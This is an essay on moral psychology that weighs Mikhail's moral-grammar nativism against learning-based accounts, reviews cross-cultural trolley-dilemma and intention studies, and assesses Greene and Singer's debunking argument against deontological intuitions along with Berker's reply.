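The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, accepts that morality depends on human biology but denies that people have an innate moral faculty. He counts a psychological trait as innate if a person acquires it through mechanisms dedicated to that trait. He compares three sorts of innate trait to animals:

- An insect's behaviour may follow a fixed programme.
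- A blue-headed wrasse, a fish, has two possible sexes, and its circumstances determine which one it has. When the male leader of a group dies, the largest female becomes male.
- A starling can learn an open-ended range of songs, but it does so with an ability that evolved for learning songs.

Prinz contrasts these with a pigeon that the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained to play a toy piano. The pigeon used a general ability to learn from rewards, and nobody would call piano-playing innate in pigeons. Other skills are by-products of more specialised abilities. In a flea circus, for example, fleas seem to play catch because the trainer has coated the ball in a chemical they instinctively push away. Prinz thinks morality is also a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes.

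He argues that to infer innateness from a universal moral rule, a nativist has to show that the rule really is universal, that no good alternative explanation exists, and that the innate abilities behind it are specific to morality. Every society might forbid some kinds of harm because no society could survive otherwise. People also dislike seeing their friends hurt, which could lead them to make rules against harm without an innate rule to guide them.

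Prinz doubts that there is a universal rule against harm, since societies have tolerated harm for punishment, conquest, beauty and fun. He thinks the claim that people everywhere avoid harm unless they have an overriding reason for it is empty without a principled list of those reasons, because "avoid it except when it's all right" is true of any action.

Mikhail answered this in a 2009 article on homicide in criminal law, arguing that the prohibition of homicide is universal or nearly so, and that legal systems recognise a fairly short list of justifications and excuses, such as self-defence and insanity. If he is right, the rule is not empty, because its exceptions are specified in advance. But societies could still have developed similar laws to solve a similar problem, so his reply does not address Prinz's demand that nativists rule out other explanations.

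Prinz and Mikhail also start from different ideas of what a moral judgement is. For Prinz, to think an act wrong is to be disposed to feel guilt or shame about doing it and anger or a similar emotion at others who do it. On that definition, looking for innate morality means looking for dedicated moral emotions, and Mikhail's structural descriptions would not count. Mikhail rejects the definition, so he can reply that Prinz has looked in the wrong place. Prinz's evidence for his definition includes James Blair's 1995 finding that psychopaths, who lack normal negative emotions, fail to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Later evidence supports the definition less well. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners how many offences in a list were moral ones, and the more psychopathic prisoners identified them about as well as the others.

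### Sterelny on the child's environment

The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees that children develop moral judgement early and reliably, but in *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010) he explains this by their environment. Children grow up among adults who tell stories, gossip and settle quarrels, and whose faces show how they feel about what others do. They also play with other children, who object loudly to unfair treatment. Earlier generations have in effect organised these surroundings in ways that help children learn. In the same way, nearly every child in a literate society learns to read, although reading is not innate.

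Mikhail's defenders can reply that even a large amount of information may be of the wrong kind. The philosopher Susan Dwyer, who helped to develop the comparison with language, has argued that adults mostly correct particular acts and rarely explain the general distinctions behind their corrections. A child can therefore hear many corrections without being told whether the rule concerns harm, intention or physical contact.

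The point about explicit teaching is fair, but it assumes that a child cannot extract a general rule from particular examples. That depends on how powerful children's learning abilities are, and neither Sterelny's description of a rich environment nor Dwyer's description of a poor one settles the question.

### Dupoux and Jacob on the comparison with grammar

The cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob attacked the comparison with language more directly in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal* (2007). They argued that a person can process the grammar of a sentence without drawing on much other knowledge, but judging an act requires beliefs about what people want, know and are likely to do. They also argued that the branching structure in Mikhail's act trees belongs to people's general understanding of action. For example, people understand that boiling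 water is a means of making tea and that steam on the window is a side effect, without making any moral judgement.

They also doubted that moral differences resemble differences between languages. In Chomsky's theory, universal grammar leaves certain options open, and a child's experience selects among them. English puts prepositions before nouns, for example, while Japanese puts the equivalent words after them. Moral disagreements, by contrast, are often about how much weight to give values that both sides recognise. Hauser and his co-authors asked whether speakers of different moral grammars would find each other as incomprehensible as speakers of Chinese and Italian do. Presumably they would not, since people who disagree about capital punishment understand each other quite well.

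Dwyer and Hauser replied in 2008 that Dupoux and Jacob had demanded too close a match between morality and language. They argued that the comparison was useful for suggesting research questions, and that a moral faculty could use information from other systems and still have its own principles. This reply defends the research programme well but weakens the case for innate moral rules. If morality can differ from language in so many ways, evidence that grammar is innate gives little reason to think that moral rules are.

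### Learning a narrow rule from a few examples

According to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, researchers have since moved away from strong nativist assumptions and become more interested in how people learn morality. Cushman's theory of cached action values is one account of this learning. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues propose another, in which children unconsciously use statistical reasoning to infer which rule best explains the examples they encounter.

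Suppose a child hears adults object when someone hits, bites, pushes or scratches another child. The adults might be enforcing a narrow rule against causing harm, or a broader rule that also requires people to prevent harm, for example by stopping a dog from biting someone. All of these examples fit both rules, so a learner who only eliminated rules that conflicted with the evidence could never choose between them.

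A statistical learner can, because the broad rule makes the examples more of a coincidence. If it were the real rule, the child should sooner or later have heard somebody blamed for letting harm happen. Suppose the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case and the broad rule covers those 4 and another 4, and that each example is equally likely to be any kind that the rule covers. The probability of a particular example is then 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. For *k* independent examples that fit both rules:

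odds for the narrow rule = prior odds × (8/4)^*k*

With five examples, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1 (2⁵). Psychologists call this the *size principle* and have used it to explain how children who hear "Dalmatian" applied only to Dalmatians work out that it does not mean "dog".

The table gives the learner's confidence in the narrow rule for two starting points.

| Examples of harmful acts | Evidence for the narrow rule | Confidence if both rules start equal | Confidence if the broad rule starts 10 times as likely |
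|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 76% |

A single clear example of someone breaking the rule by letting harm happen would reverse the conclusion, because the narrow rule does not cover such cases.

Nichols and colleagues tested this on adults by showing them examples of people breaking unfamiliar rules. Participants usually took a rule to apply only to acts when all the offenders had actively done something, but took it to apply more broadly when the examples included someone who had let something happen. The researchers also found, in transcripts of adults talking to young children, that the adults overwhelmingly objected to what a child did rather than what the child allowed to happen.

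The transcripts bear on the claim that children's experience is too poor to teach them the rules. They suggest that children get few examples and no explanation, as Mikhail says, but that the examples form a pattern from which a good learner could infer the rule. The experiments are less direct evidence, since adults already know many rules about acts and may have used this knowledge to guess the new ones. But they do show that people readily change their view of a rule's scope after seeing very few examples.

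The calculation also depends on how adults choose what to comment on. Suppose the broad rule is correct, but nine out of ten of adults' comments are about harmful acts because acts are easier to notice. Each kind of act then has a probability of 0.9/4 under the broad rule, compared with 1/4 under the narrow one. Five examples now favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)⁵, or about 1.7 to 1. A learner who ignored this bias would be more confident in the narrow rule than the evidence justifies. Adults surely find hitting easier to notice than failing to prevent a bite, so either children's inference is less rational than it appears or children need more evidence than the original calculation suggests.

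The example explains why someone might think it worse to kill than to let die, but not why most people distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case. The bystander causes a death in both, so a rule against causing harm would forbid both acts. To learn Mikhail's distinction in the same way, a child would need examples in which adults objected to harm as a means or an end but not to harm as a foreseen side effect. Such examples may be rare, and parents also tell children off for harm they cause as a side effect, such as knocking over a younger sister on the way to the biscuits.

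Statistical learning also has to start with some candidate rules. A child who could not represent the difference between causing harm and allowing it would have no narrow rule to prefer, however many examples she heard. Mikhail could say that these candidates are the innate moral knowledge he argues for. Dupoux and Jacob's point about action suggests instead that children get the concepts of cause, intention and side effect from understanding human action in general. They would then need innate abilities, but not innate moral rules. This would still not explain why children treat some of the rules they infer as moral and others as mere convention.

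In *Is Morality a Gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) argues that even research on moral learning has a nativist bias. She distinguishes learning *about* other people, as one might learn about the weather, from learning *from* them, which means acquiring something they already know. An adult can pass on a moral rule without meaning to, by wincing or by choosing a disapproving word. If children learn morality this way, they can copy the distinctions other people already draw instead of rediscovering each one. This makes the child's task easier but doesn't explain how anyone first came to draw those distinctions.

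### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Researchers could help settle the question by making long recordings of children's daily lives and testing the same children's moral judgements. If children whose parents often blame people for failing to help come to apply rules more broadly, that would support the view that the rules are learned. Mikhail's claim that children's experience is too poor to teach them the rules would look much stronger if children drew the same distinctions at about the same age whatever they heard. Families share genes as well as conversation, so the best version of this study would include adopted children.

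Researchers could also try to teach children unnatural rules. They could invent a game in which damaging something is wrong as a side effect but acceptable as a means, and compare how easily children learn this rule and its opposite. If the two rules cover the same number of cases and the children hear equally clear examples of each, the size principle favours neither. A child who learns only from the examples should find them about equally easy, while a child with Mikhail's principles should find the reversed rule harder. Previous experience could also make the reversed rule harder, so the children would need to be as young as possible, and the researchers would have to know what they had already heard about side effects.

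A difference would still not show that the bias is specific to morality. To test that, the same children would need to learn a matching pair of rules that don't involve harm, such as rules about which moves count in a game. If they found the reversed rule just as hard there, the bias would probably come from how people understand actions in general. To support Mikhail's view, they would have to struggle with the reversed rule mainly when somebody gets hurt.

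## How far moral intuitions agree across cultures

If children are born with moral rules, or infer the same rules from similar evidence, people in different societies should share at least some moral intuitions, though nobody expects them to share them all. The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, in *Moral status of accidents*, points out that some countries imprison people for being gay while others recognise gay marriage. Mikhail's claim is about the principles behind people's judgements, which might be the same even where the judgements differ.

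### What could be universal

To say that intuitions about the trolley cases are universal could mean any of these:

- The same share of people approves of each act in every society.
- Every society ranks the acts in the same order.
- People in every society judge the acts by the same principles.

The table gives invented approval rates for two countries.

| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
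| Country A | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Country B | 60% | 45% | 15% |

People in both countries rank the cases in the same order, but their approval rates differ by at least 30 percentage points. People in Country A approve of the push about as often as people in Country B approve of the switch.

Even if people in the two countries ranked the cases in the same order, that would not show that they share principles either. People in Country A might object to pushing the man mainly because it takes muscular force, and people in Country B mainly because it uses him as a means. They would then disagree about dropping him through a trapdoor, which uses him as a means without muscular force.

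### Trolley cases in more than 40 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to the three standard trolley cases. Participants answered on the website of the Moral Machine, an experiment on self-driving cars. Each participant saw all three cases in random order and chose what the bystander should do. The researchers included only countries where at least 200 people had answered all three.

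The three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries. On average, 81% of a country's participants chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. An earlier project, Many Labs 2, found the same order less consistently, probably because its samples were smaller. Support for acting was higher in the switch case than in the loop case in 17 of its 19 countries, but the difference was significant in only 11.

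The average for the footbridge case is more than four times the 12% in the 2007 web survey. The wording of the question does not easily explain the gap, because saying that someone *should* push the man is a stronger claim than saying that someone may. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that approval of such sacrifices has risen for decades and reached about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. They also acknowledge that their sample was unusual. Of the about 20,000 participants who gave personal details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, college-educated people in Seoul and São Paulo may resemble each other more than they resemble older people in their own countries, so the study could overstate how far whole societies agree.

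Approval rates varied between countries. Participants in China and Japan were much less willing to sacrifice the one than participants in the United States, but other Asian countries differed a lot from those two. Awad and colleagues tried to explain the variation with *relational mobility*, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other research had found that people place less trust in someone who endorses these sacrifices. Losing a friend's trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing such views, or even holding them. In the 23 countries with an estimate of relational mobility, higher mobility went with more approval in all three cases (correlations from 0.56 to 0.67). The explanation is plausible but tentative, because the correlation came mostly from the Asian countries, while the evidence about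 trust came from Western ones.

Awad and colleagues thought basic cognitive processes explained the shared order better than cultural norms did. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they had no evidence for this. The objection is fair, since every society has reason to discourage people from attacking each other by hand, and similar norms could produce the same order. The order also does little to decide between Greene and Mikhail, because both expect the push to be the least acceptable act. If anything, the sizes of the gaps count against Mikhail's theory. His two rules forbid the act in the loop case as well as the push, but the loop case was only 9 points below the switch case and 21 points above the footbridge case.

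### Personal force and intention

Researchers have to vary the features of the cases separately to find out which ones matter in different cultures. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) did this by repeating Greene's 2009 experiments on personal force with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Participants rated one version of the trolley case and one of the speedboat case from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 9 ("completely acceptable"). The researchers sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters and analysed the ratings rather than the percentage who approved.

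The table shows how each feature changed the average rating in the trolley cases.

| Comparison | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man with a pole instead of dropping him through a trapdoor | −0.85 | −1.10 | −0.59 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor instead of diverting the trolley | −0.99 | −1.47 | −1.46 |
| Extra effect of personal force when the harm is a means | +0.11 | −1.00 | −1.23 |

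The effect of personal force (first row) was clear in all three clusters and also appeared in the speedboat cases. This supports Greene's account, because Mikhail's rules give no role to muscular force.

The second row better supports Mikhail's theory. Neither act involves personal force, but people in every cluster objected more to the one that used the man as a means. In 2009, Greene and colleagues found no such difference between their two loop cases. However, the trapdoor comparison is less well controlled than theirs, because opening a trapdoor also endangers a man who was nowhere near the track.

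The third row shows the results for Greene's claim that personal force matters more when the harm is a means. Bago and colleagues counted an effect as established only if the data were at least ten times as likely with the effect as without it. The Western result easily met this threshold. The Southern result just missed it, at 9.4 times, and the Eastern data did not favour either possibility. The researchers had wanted 1,800 usable participants per cluster for this test but had only 690 in the South and 323 in the East, so the effect may also exist in those two clusters.

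The researchers excluded anyone who already knew this kind of dilemma, found the material confusing or failed an attention check. These and other exclusions removed 81% of the sample. The effects of personal force and intention remained when the researchers included everyone they had excluded.

Even if people everywhere distinguish means from side effects, they may not be applying a moral principle. Cushman and Young (2011) found that this distinction and the one between acts and omissions also affect non-moral judgements, and their evidence suggests that both distinctions affect moral judgement through these non-moral ones. People in every country might share a way of working out causes and intentions, as Dupoux and Jacob argued, without sharing any moral rules.

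Both international studies also relied mostly on young, educated people with internet access. Researchers have tested trolley cases on a few more isolated groups, with conflicting results. Gawronski and Ng describe a study in which people from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to give utilitarian answers. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of utilitarian solutions among small farmers in Nicaragua, so living in a small farming society evidently does not push people's answers in one direction.

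### Intentions in small-scale societies

Accidentally hitting someone is not battery under Mikhail's definition, and judges in modern legal systems would agree. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere take intentions into account this way. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

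Participants heard stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the perpetrator acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the perpetrator had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the perpetrator's reputation.

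Overall, the odds of a judgement one step more severe were five times higher when the act was intentional. The effect of intent varied with the type of wrong, from a factor of 20 for theft to a statistically non-significant 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some small-scale societies, people judged someone who poisoned a well by accident about as harshly as someone who did it on purpose.

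The samples were small for such detailed comparisons. Each society had about 32 participants, and each participant heard only one story in which the wrong was explicitly deliberate. As a result, only about eight people per society judged the deliberate version of any particular wrong. The Yasawa and Himba results are therefore evidence that intent matters less in those societies, but weaker evidence that it does not matter at all.

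The researchers also asked about possible excuses for hitting someone. All ten societies treated self-defence and necessity as excuses. In the necessity example, someone hits a person who is blocking the way to a bucket needed to put out a fire. This supports Mikhail's claim that societies recognise a short list of justifications. But insanity and honest mistakes, which were strong excuses in Los Angeles, made no difference in Yasawa. An onlooker can see a fire or an attacker, but recognising a mistake requires knowing something about what the person believed. Yasawa belongs to a region where anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons, which might explain why people there accepted only some of the excuses.

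Barrett and colleagues concluded that people in every society sometimes consider an agent's reasons, but not that they do so for most wrongs. They noted that even in Los Angeles, a driver can be guilty of speeding without meaning to speed. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) likewise states that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in some contexts.

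People may also understand intention but be answering a question that doesn't depend on it. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe people in Madagascar who expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. The same people take intention into account when they reason about other wrongs, and even about who is to blame for incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that incest raises a second and more troubling issue, about what would become of society, to which the couple's intentions are irrelevant. Likewise, a villager might call the accidental poisoning of a well "very bad" because of what it did to the village. This explanation works less well for the ratings of deserved punishment, which closely followed the ratings of badness.

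### Acts and omissions in a Mayan community

In most populations that psychologists have studied, people think it worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen. In 2010, Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser reported an exception among rural Mayans in Mexico, to whom they read moral dilemmas in the participants' own language, Tseltal. Like people elsewhere, the participants judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, but they did not judge harmful acts worse than harmful omissions. A less rural and more educated Mayan group did judge harmful acts worse.

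Follow-up questions suggested that the rural participants had understood the stories and thought that a person who acts does more to cause the harm than one who stands by, yet they did not condemn the acts more. This is a problem for any theory in which that difference in causation is enough to make acts seem worse.

According to The Psychologist magazine, Abarbanell and Hauser suspected that the explanation lay in the community's "highly intertwined social relations and their associated obligations". Where everyone owes everyone else help, a person who lets a neighbour die has broken a duty. If this is right, the Mayan participants might accept Foot's idea that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help strangers, but regard hardly anyone in the village as a stranger. Researchers could test this by asking the participants about omissions that harm outsiders.

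### Principles with settings that cultures vary

Moral grammarians answer such findings with an analogy to language. Universal grammar leaves some options open for each language, and a universal moral grammar could likewise combine fixed principles with settings that vary by culture. Hauser (2008) argued in his Tanner Lectures that cultures select among options that human biology presents, with one selection leading to Korean and another to French. He thought the same sort of selection determines which killings a society permits or punishes.

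The Mayan result could then reflect a setting for whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. Children in the Mayan village would learn one value and children in most other places the other, while the distinction between means and side effects would be fixed everywhere.

The obvious objection is that a theorist can add a setting for every difference anthropologists find. Suppose researchers test whether a society distinguishes acts from omissions, means from side effects, intended harm from accidents, and touching from not touching. Each distinction may or may not matter, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns. If each distinction has its own setting, the theory allows all 16, so no result can count against it. If one setting controls all four, the theory allows only two patterns, and any of the other 14 would refute it.

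Settings are useful in linguistics because a single setting can explain several differences between languages. English speakers put verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, and Japanese speakers reverse both orders. A moral setting would be equally useful if, for example, communities that condemn letting someone die as strongly as killing also condemned keeping quiet as strongly as lying.

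The evidence so far does not fit this model well. The rural Mayans made one of the two distinctions about harm but not the other, so a single setting cannot control both. Barrett and colleagues found that intent mattered for some wrongs but not others within one society, which would require separate settings for theft and poisoning, or a further principle to explain the difference. The influence of intent also varied by degree, whereas a setting normally has one of two values.

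A theory of learning can explain the Mayan result more simply. If children in the village often hear people blamed for failing to help, the statistical learners that Nichols and colleagues describe would infer a rule that covers omissions too. To show that settings explain more than learning does, moral grammarians would need to list the settings in advance and predict which differences should occur together.

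### Disagreement within each country

Disagreement within a culture is also a problem for the idea of a shared moral competence. In a country with the average approval rate of 51% for the push, two people chosen at random would disagree about it half the time. English speakers agree more than this about whether "a red big bus" sounds right.

On average across the 42 countries, 81% of participants approved of the switch and 51% approved of the push. These averages also limit how many people can have made the distinction that Greene and Mikhail set out to explain, approving of the switch but rejecting the push. The share cannot exceed the 49% who rejected the push. It is smallest if everyone who approved of the push also approved of the switch, which gives 81% − 51% = 30%. So in an average country, only between 30% and 49% of participants made the distinction, and most of the others gave the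 same answer to both cases. A country can therefore have higher approval for the switch than for the push even if fewer than half of its participants distinguish the cases in this way.

Mikhail could attribute the disagreement to performance, but that would mean about half of all participants made an error over the footbridge case, which is one of the simplest. A better defence is that people agree about which act is worse but differ over how bad an act must be before they reject it. People who approve of both acts, only the switch, or neither could all think the push is worse. Researchers could look for this agreement by having each person rate several cases. Bago and colleagues gave each participant only one type of case, so their ratings compare groups of people. Even if researchers found such agreement, it would not be agreement on Mikhail's two rules, which should give everyone the same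 answer.

He could also allow settings to differ between individuals. But children who grow up hearing the same language end up with the same basic word order. If people who grow up in the same town can end up with different moral settings, they do not acquire those settings the way children acquire a grammar.

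## Can psychology discredit moral intuitions?

In an average country in the 42-country study, participants split about evenly on whether the bystander should push the man off the footbridge. If one group is mistaken, knowing how people reach their verdicts might help identify which. A debunking argument gives the process that produced a belief as a reason to trust it less. Greene and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer have made such an argument against deontological intuitions.

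### The argument against deontology

Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) argues that deontological philosophers mostly construct justifications for judgements they have already reached through emotion. The title comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, who joked that Kant wrote against the scholars in support of popular prejudice.

He begins with evidence that people invent reasons for their choices. In one experiment, people chose between pairs of tights laid out in a row and said they had chosen for the knit or the elasticity. The pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer the ones on the right. Another study tested a patient whose brain hemispheres could not communicate with each other. His right hemisphere saw a snow scene, and his left hand picked out a picture of a shovel to match it. His left hemisphere, which was dominant for language, had seen only a chicken claw. When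 the researchers asked about the shovel, he said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

Greene then imagines a friend called Alice, who explains her opinion of everyone she dates by their wit, charm or kindness. After scores of dates, she has liked everyone over six feet four and nobody shorter. Her friends don't need to examine her reasons one by one to conclude that she is rationalising, because height predicts her verdicts and has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives.

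Greene thinks emotion predicts the verdicts of deontological philosophers, just as height predicts Alice's. Thomson and the philosopher Frances Kamm defend complicated theories of rights that allow the bystander to turn the trolley but not to push the man, and pushing him happens to be the act that upsets people. Some philosophers argue that we must rescue a child drowning in front of us but need not pay to save a starving child abroad, and the nearby child happens to move us more. Kant could have explained these matches by supposing that God gave people emotions that fit the moral law, but Greene thinks modern deontologists need another explanation.

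His own explanation is that people evolved a strong aversion to close-range violence because, for most of human history, they could hurt each other only at close range. Singer made the same suggestion in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He argued that it makes no moral difference whether a killer used a method available to our distant ancestors or one that has existed for only two centuries.

Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

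| Step | Claim | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic emotional responses drive deontological answers to cases like the footbridge. | Empirical |
| 2 | These responses depend on whether a harm is "up close and personal". | Empirical |
| 3 | Whether a harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference. | Moral |
| 4 | A judgement that depends on a morally irrelevant feature deserves little trust. | About evidence |
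| 5 | So deontological answers to such cases deserve little trust. | Follows from 1–4 |
| 6 | Deontological theories match these emotional responses, and people often invent reasons for responses they cannot explain. | Empirical |
| 7 | So deontological theories are probably rationalisations. | Inferred from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Utilitarian answers come from reasoning that does not depend on morally irrelevant features. | Partly empirical, partly moral |
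| 9 | So utilitarian answers deserve more trust. | Follows from 5 and 8 |

Greene and Singer both accept that they need a moral premise, so they are not trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". Greene describes the charge of rationalisation as an inference to the best explanation of the evidence, not a proof.

Discrediting an intuition does not show that it is false. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the push is wrong. She thinks she would feel that such an act was wrong 90% of the time if it was wrong, and 30% of the time if it was permissible. Feeling that the push is wrong should then raise her confidence to 75%. If she learns that she would have the feeling equally often either way, her confidence should return to 50%. She would need a separate reason to accept utilitarianism before concluding that the bystander should push the man, which is why the claims about utilitarian answers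 matter.

### Berker's reply

The philosopher Selim Berker replied to Greene and Singer in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), which distinguishes four arguments that one might find in their work. He considers three of them plainly bad, and suspects that Greene and Singer sometimes draw rhetorical force from them without officially relying on them.

The crudest of the bad arguments against deontological intuitions is that they are emotional and so carry no weight. This needs a reason to think that emotions are unreliable guides to morality, and a long tradition in philosophy treats them as a way of discovering moral truths. A more careful version says that emotional responses are quick rules of thumb, and that such rules lead to mistakes in other areas. But psychologists can identify mistakes in people's judgements of probability because they know the right answers, whereas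 in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are. The remaining bad argument is that deontological intuitions evolved for an environment we no longer live in. But evolution also produced the abilities behind utilitarian intuitions, mathematics and science.

Berker thinks the best argument is the one about morally irrelevant features, and he has four objections to it. The first is that nobody has established which features deontological intuitions respond to. In one of Kamm's cases, five people are sitting on a turntable in the path of a trolley. A bystander can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but the turntable will then ram into someone else and kill him. By Greene's 2001 criteria this is a personal harm, but Kamm thinks it is permissible.

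The features that moral intuitions respond to may not seem morally irrelevant once somebody identifies them correctly. Hardly anyone thinks it matters morally whether a killer uses his bare hands, but many people think it matters whether an agent creates a new threat to somebody or deflects an existing one, a distinction used in Greene's 2001 criteria. Berker accuses Greene of a "shell game", in which he sorts the dilemmas by the formal criteria and then assesses the moral relevance of the looser notion of "up close and personal".

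A deontologist can also reverse the argument and say that utilitarian intuitions ignore features that *are* relevant, such as the fact that saving the five does nothing to compensate the man who dies. Asking which set of intuitions ignores something important reopens the old dispute between utilitarians and deontologists.

Berker's main objection is that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which would be just as strong without the word "emotional". All that matters is which features a judgement responds to and whether those features are morally relevant, and no experiment can establish their moral relevance. He allows that brain scans might provide clues. If a region active during certain moral judgements also helps people distinguish intentional acts from accidents, researchers could check whether intention explains the judgements. He compares this to a friend's suggestion to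 try a particular theorem in a proof, which may be useful even though the finished proof does not depend on her word.

This is convincing about brain scans. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane largely agree, because a judgement's reliability depends on the psychological process behind it, and two people could weigh the same evidence in the same way with different neural activity. But they note Greene's complaint that he never meant to draw moral conclusions directly from neuroscience. His argument does depend on psychology, since it is an empirical question which features people's judgements respond to.

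Suppose a teacher learns from a study that she gives higher marks to essays in neat handwriting. She did not need the study to know that handwriting is irrelevant to the quality of an argument, but without it she might never have learned that handwriting was affecting her marks. She now has a good reason to mark the essays again. The study was useful, but only in combination with a judgement about what the marks are for.

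### Greene's 2014 answer

Greene developed two replies in his 2014 article *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. Blumenthal-Barby summarises them in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*. First, research can reveal how our judgements work and so reduce our confidence in some of them. Second, it can show where people rely on automatic responses but ought to use controlled reasoning.

The first line of argument is like the study of the teacher's marking. Greene could point to his 2009 finding that people object more to sacrificing a man when the agent pushes him with muscular force. Few philosophers would say that muscular force matters morally in itself, so this is a better premise than the one about personal harm. Berker doubts the finding, partly because Greene and his colleagues did not test obvious alternatives, such as forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricking him into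 stepping backwards. If people judged those acts as harshly as the push, muscular force would not be the explanation.

Even if the finding is right, it discredits only part of the footbridge verdict. In the 2009 reanalysis of 19 dilemmas, people rated harm inflicted as a means and with muscular force as much less acceptable than harm caused as a side effect without such force, but muscular force accounted for only about half of the difference. The other half depends on the distinction between means and side effects, which many philosophers do consider morally relevant. Someone who corrected for muscular force should object to the push less strongly, but would still have a reason to object.

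Greene's second line of argument does not require a judgement about which features are relevant. An automatic response can only be as good as the experience that shaped it, whether that experience came from natural selection, a culture or the person's own trial and error. If none of these has equipped us to deal with a certain kind of problem, our automatic response would be right only by great luck, so we should rely more on conscious reasoning. In his camera analogy, this is when to switch to manual mode, although he warned in a talk published by Edge that manual mode is slow and that its user can make mistakes.

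Dale (2020) sets out the rest of the argument in *Neurons and normativity*. Greene thinks the automatic system generates deontological judgements and the manual system generates utilitarian ones, and concludes that we should trust the utilitarian judgements more on unfamiliar problems. This is a better answer to Berker than the first line of argument because it depends partly on the difference between the two systems, and it fails without the claim that deontological judgements are automatic.

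Dale criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is hard to apply. The footbridge case is unfamiliar if described as stopping a trolley with a heavy man, but familiar if described as deciding whether to kill an innocent person for the benefit of others, a choice people have long faced. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane discuss a similar difficulty, the *generality problem*, which faces any theory on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The same judgement can count as a product of emotion in general, of an aversion to killing, or of an aversion to pushing people off bridges. These processes may differ in reliability, so Greene needs a principled reason to choose one description over another.

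Another problem is that if humans evolved an alarm only for close-range violence, their calm about killing a man with a switch may be the real mistake. Evolution would have given them no suitable response to killing at a distance, just as it gave them none to starving children abroad, and Greene treats their calm about those children as a moral failing. Someone who wanted to treat the switch and footbridge cases alike could therefore decide that both acts are wrong. Thomson eventually reached that conclusion by a different argument.

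The claim that utilitarian judgements come from controlled reasoning is also weaker than when Greene first made the argument. Most people who gave a utilitarian answer in Bago and De Neys's experiment had already given it under time pressure and mental load. If we should distrust automatic responses to unfamiliar dilemmas, we should distrust many of these answers too. Greene could reply that an answer deserves trust if careful reasoning supports it, however it first came to mind. This is sensible, but a deontologist who has thought carefully about the footbridge case can give the same defence.

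### Does the argument also undercut utilitarianism?

According to Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, one worry about evolutionary debunking arguments is that, if they work at all, they support scepticism about all of morality. Kahane has also argued this in his own work.

But reasoning has to start from something. To conclude that the bystander should push the man, a utilitarian has to assume that death is bad, that more deaths are worse than fewer, and that every stranger counts equally. Arithmetic supplies none of these assumptions. If they are intuitions too, they also have a history, and natural selection surely helps explain why people find death and suffering bad.

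Greene recognises that it is hard to limit which intuitions debunking discredits. He asks whether people should feel uneasy about loving their own children more than other children if they do so only because they share genes with them. He does not think that every evolved tendency is misguided, but he leaves open which ones are. He also says that consequentialist principles, "while not true", are the best available standard for public decisions. This makes his position more consistent but weakens his objection to deontological intuitions, which was that they are unlikely to track an independent moral truth. If consequentialist principles do not track one either, he needs some other reason to prefer them, and the psychology of the footbridge case does not provide it.

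(His complaint keeps more force against philosophers like Kant, who claim that reason can discover independent moral truths. But Greene also asks whether anyone could comfortably say that she ignores distant suffering only because evolution left her insensitive to it, and that this is perfectly justified. One need not believe in moral truths to find that uncomfortable.)

Singer proposes to sort moral judgements into those with a rational basis and those that are merely products of evolution and culture. Berker calls this a false dichotomy, because a capacity can be both evolved and rational, as our capacity for mathematics presumably is.

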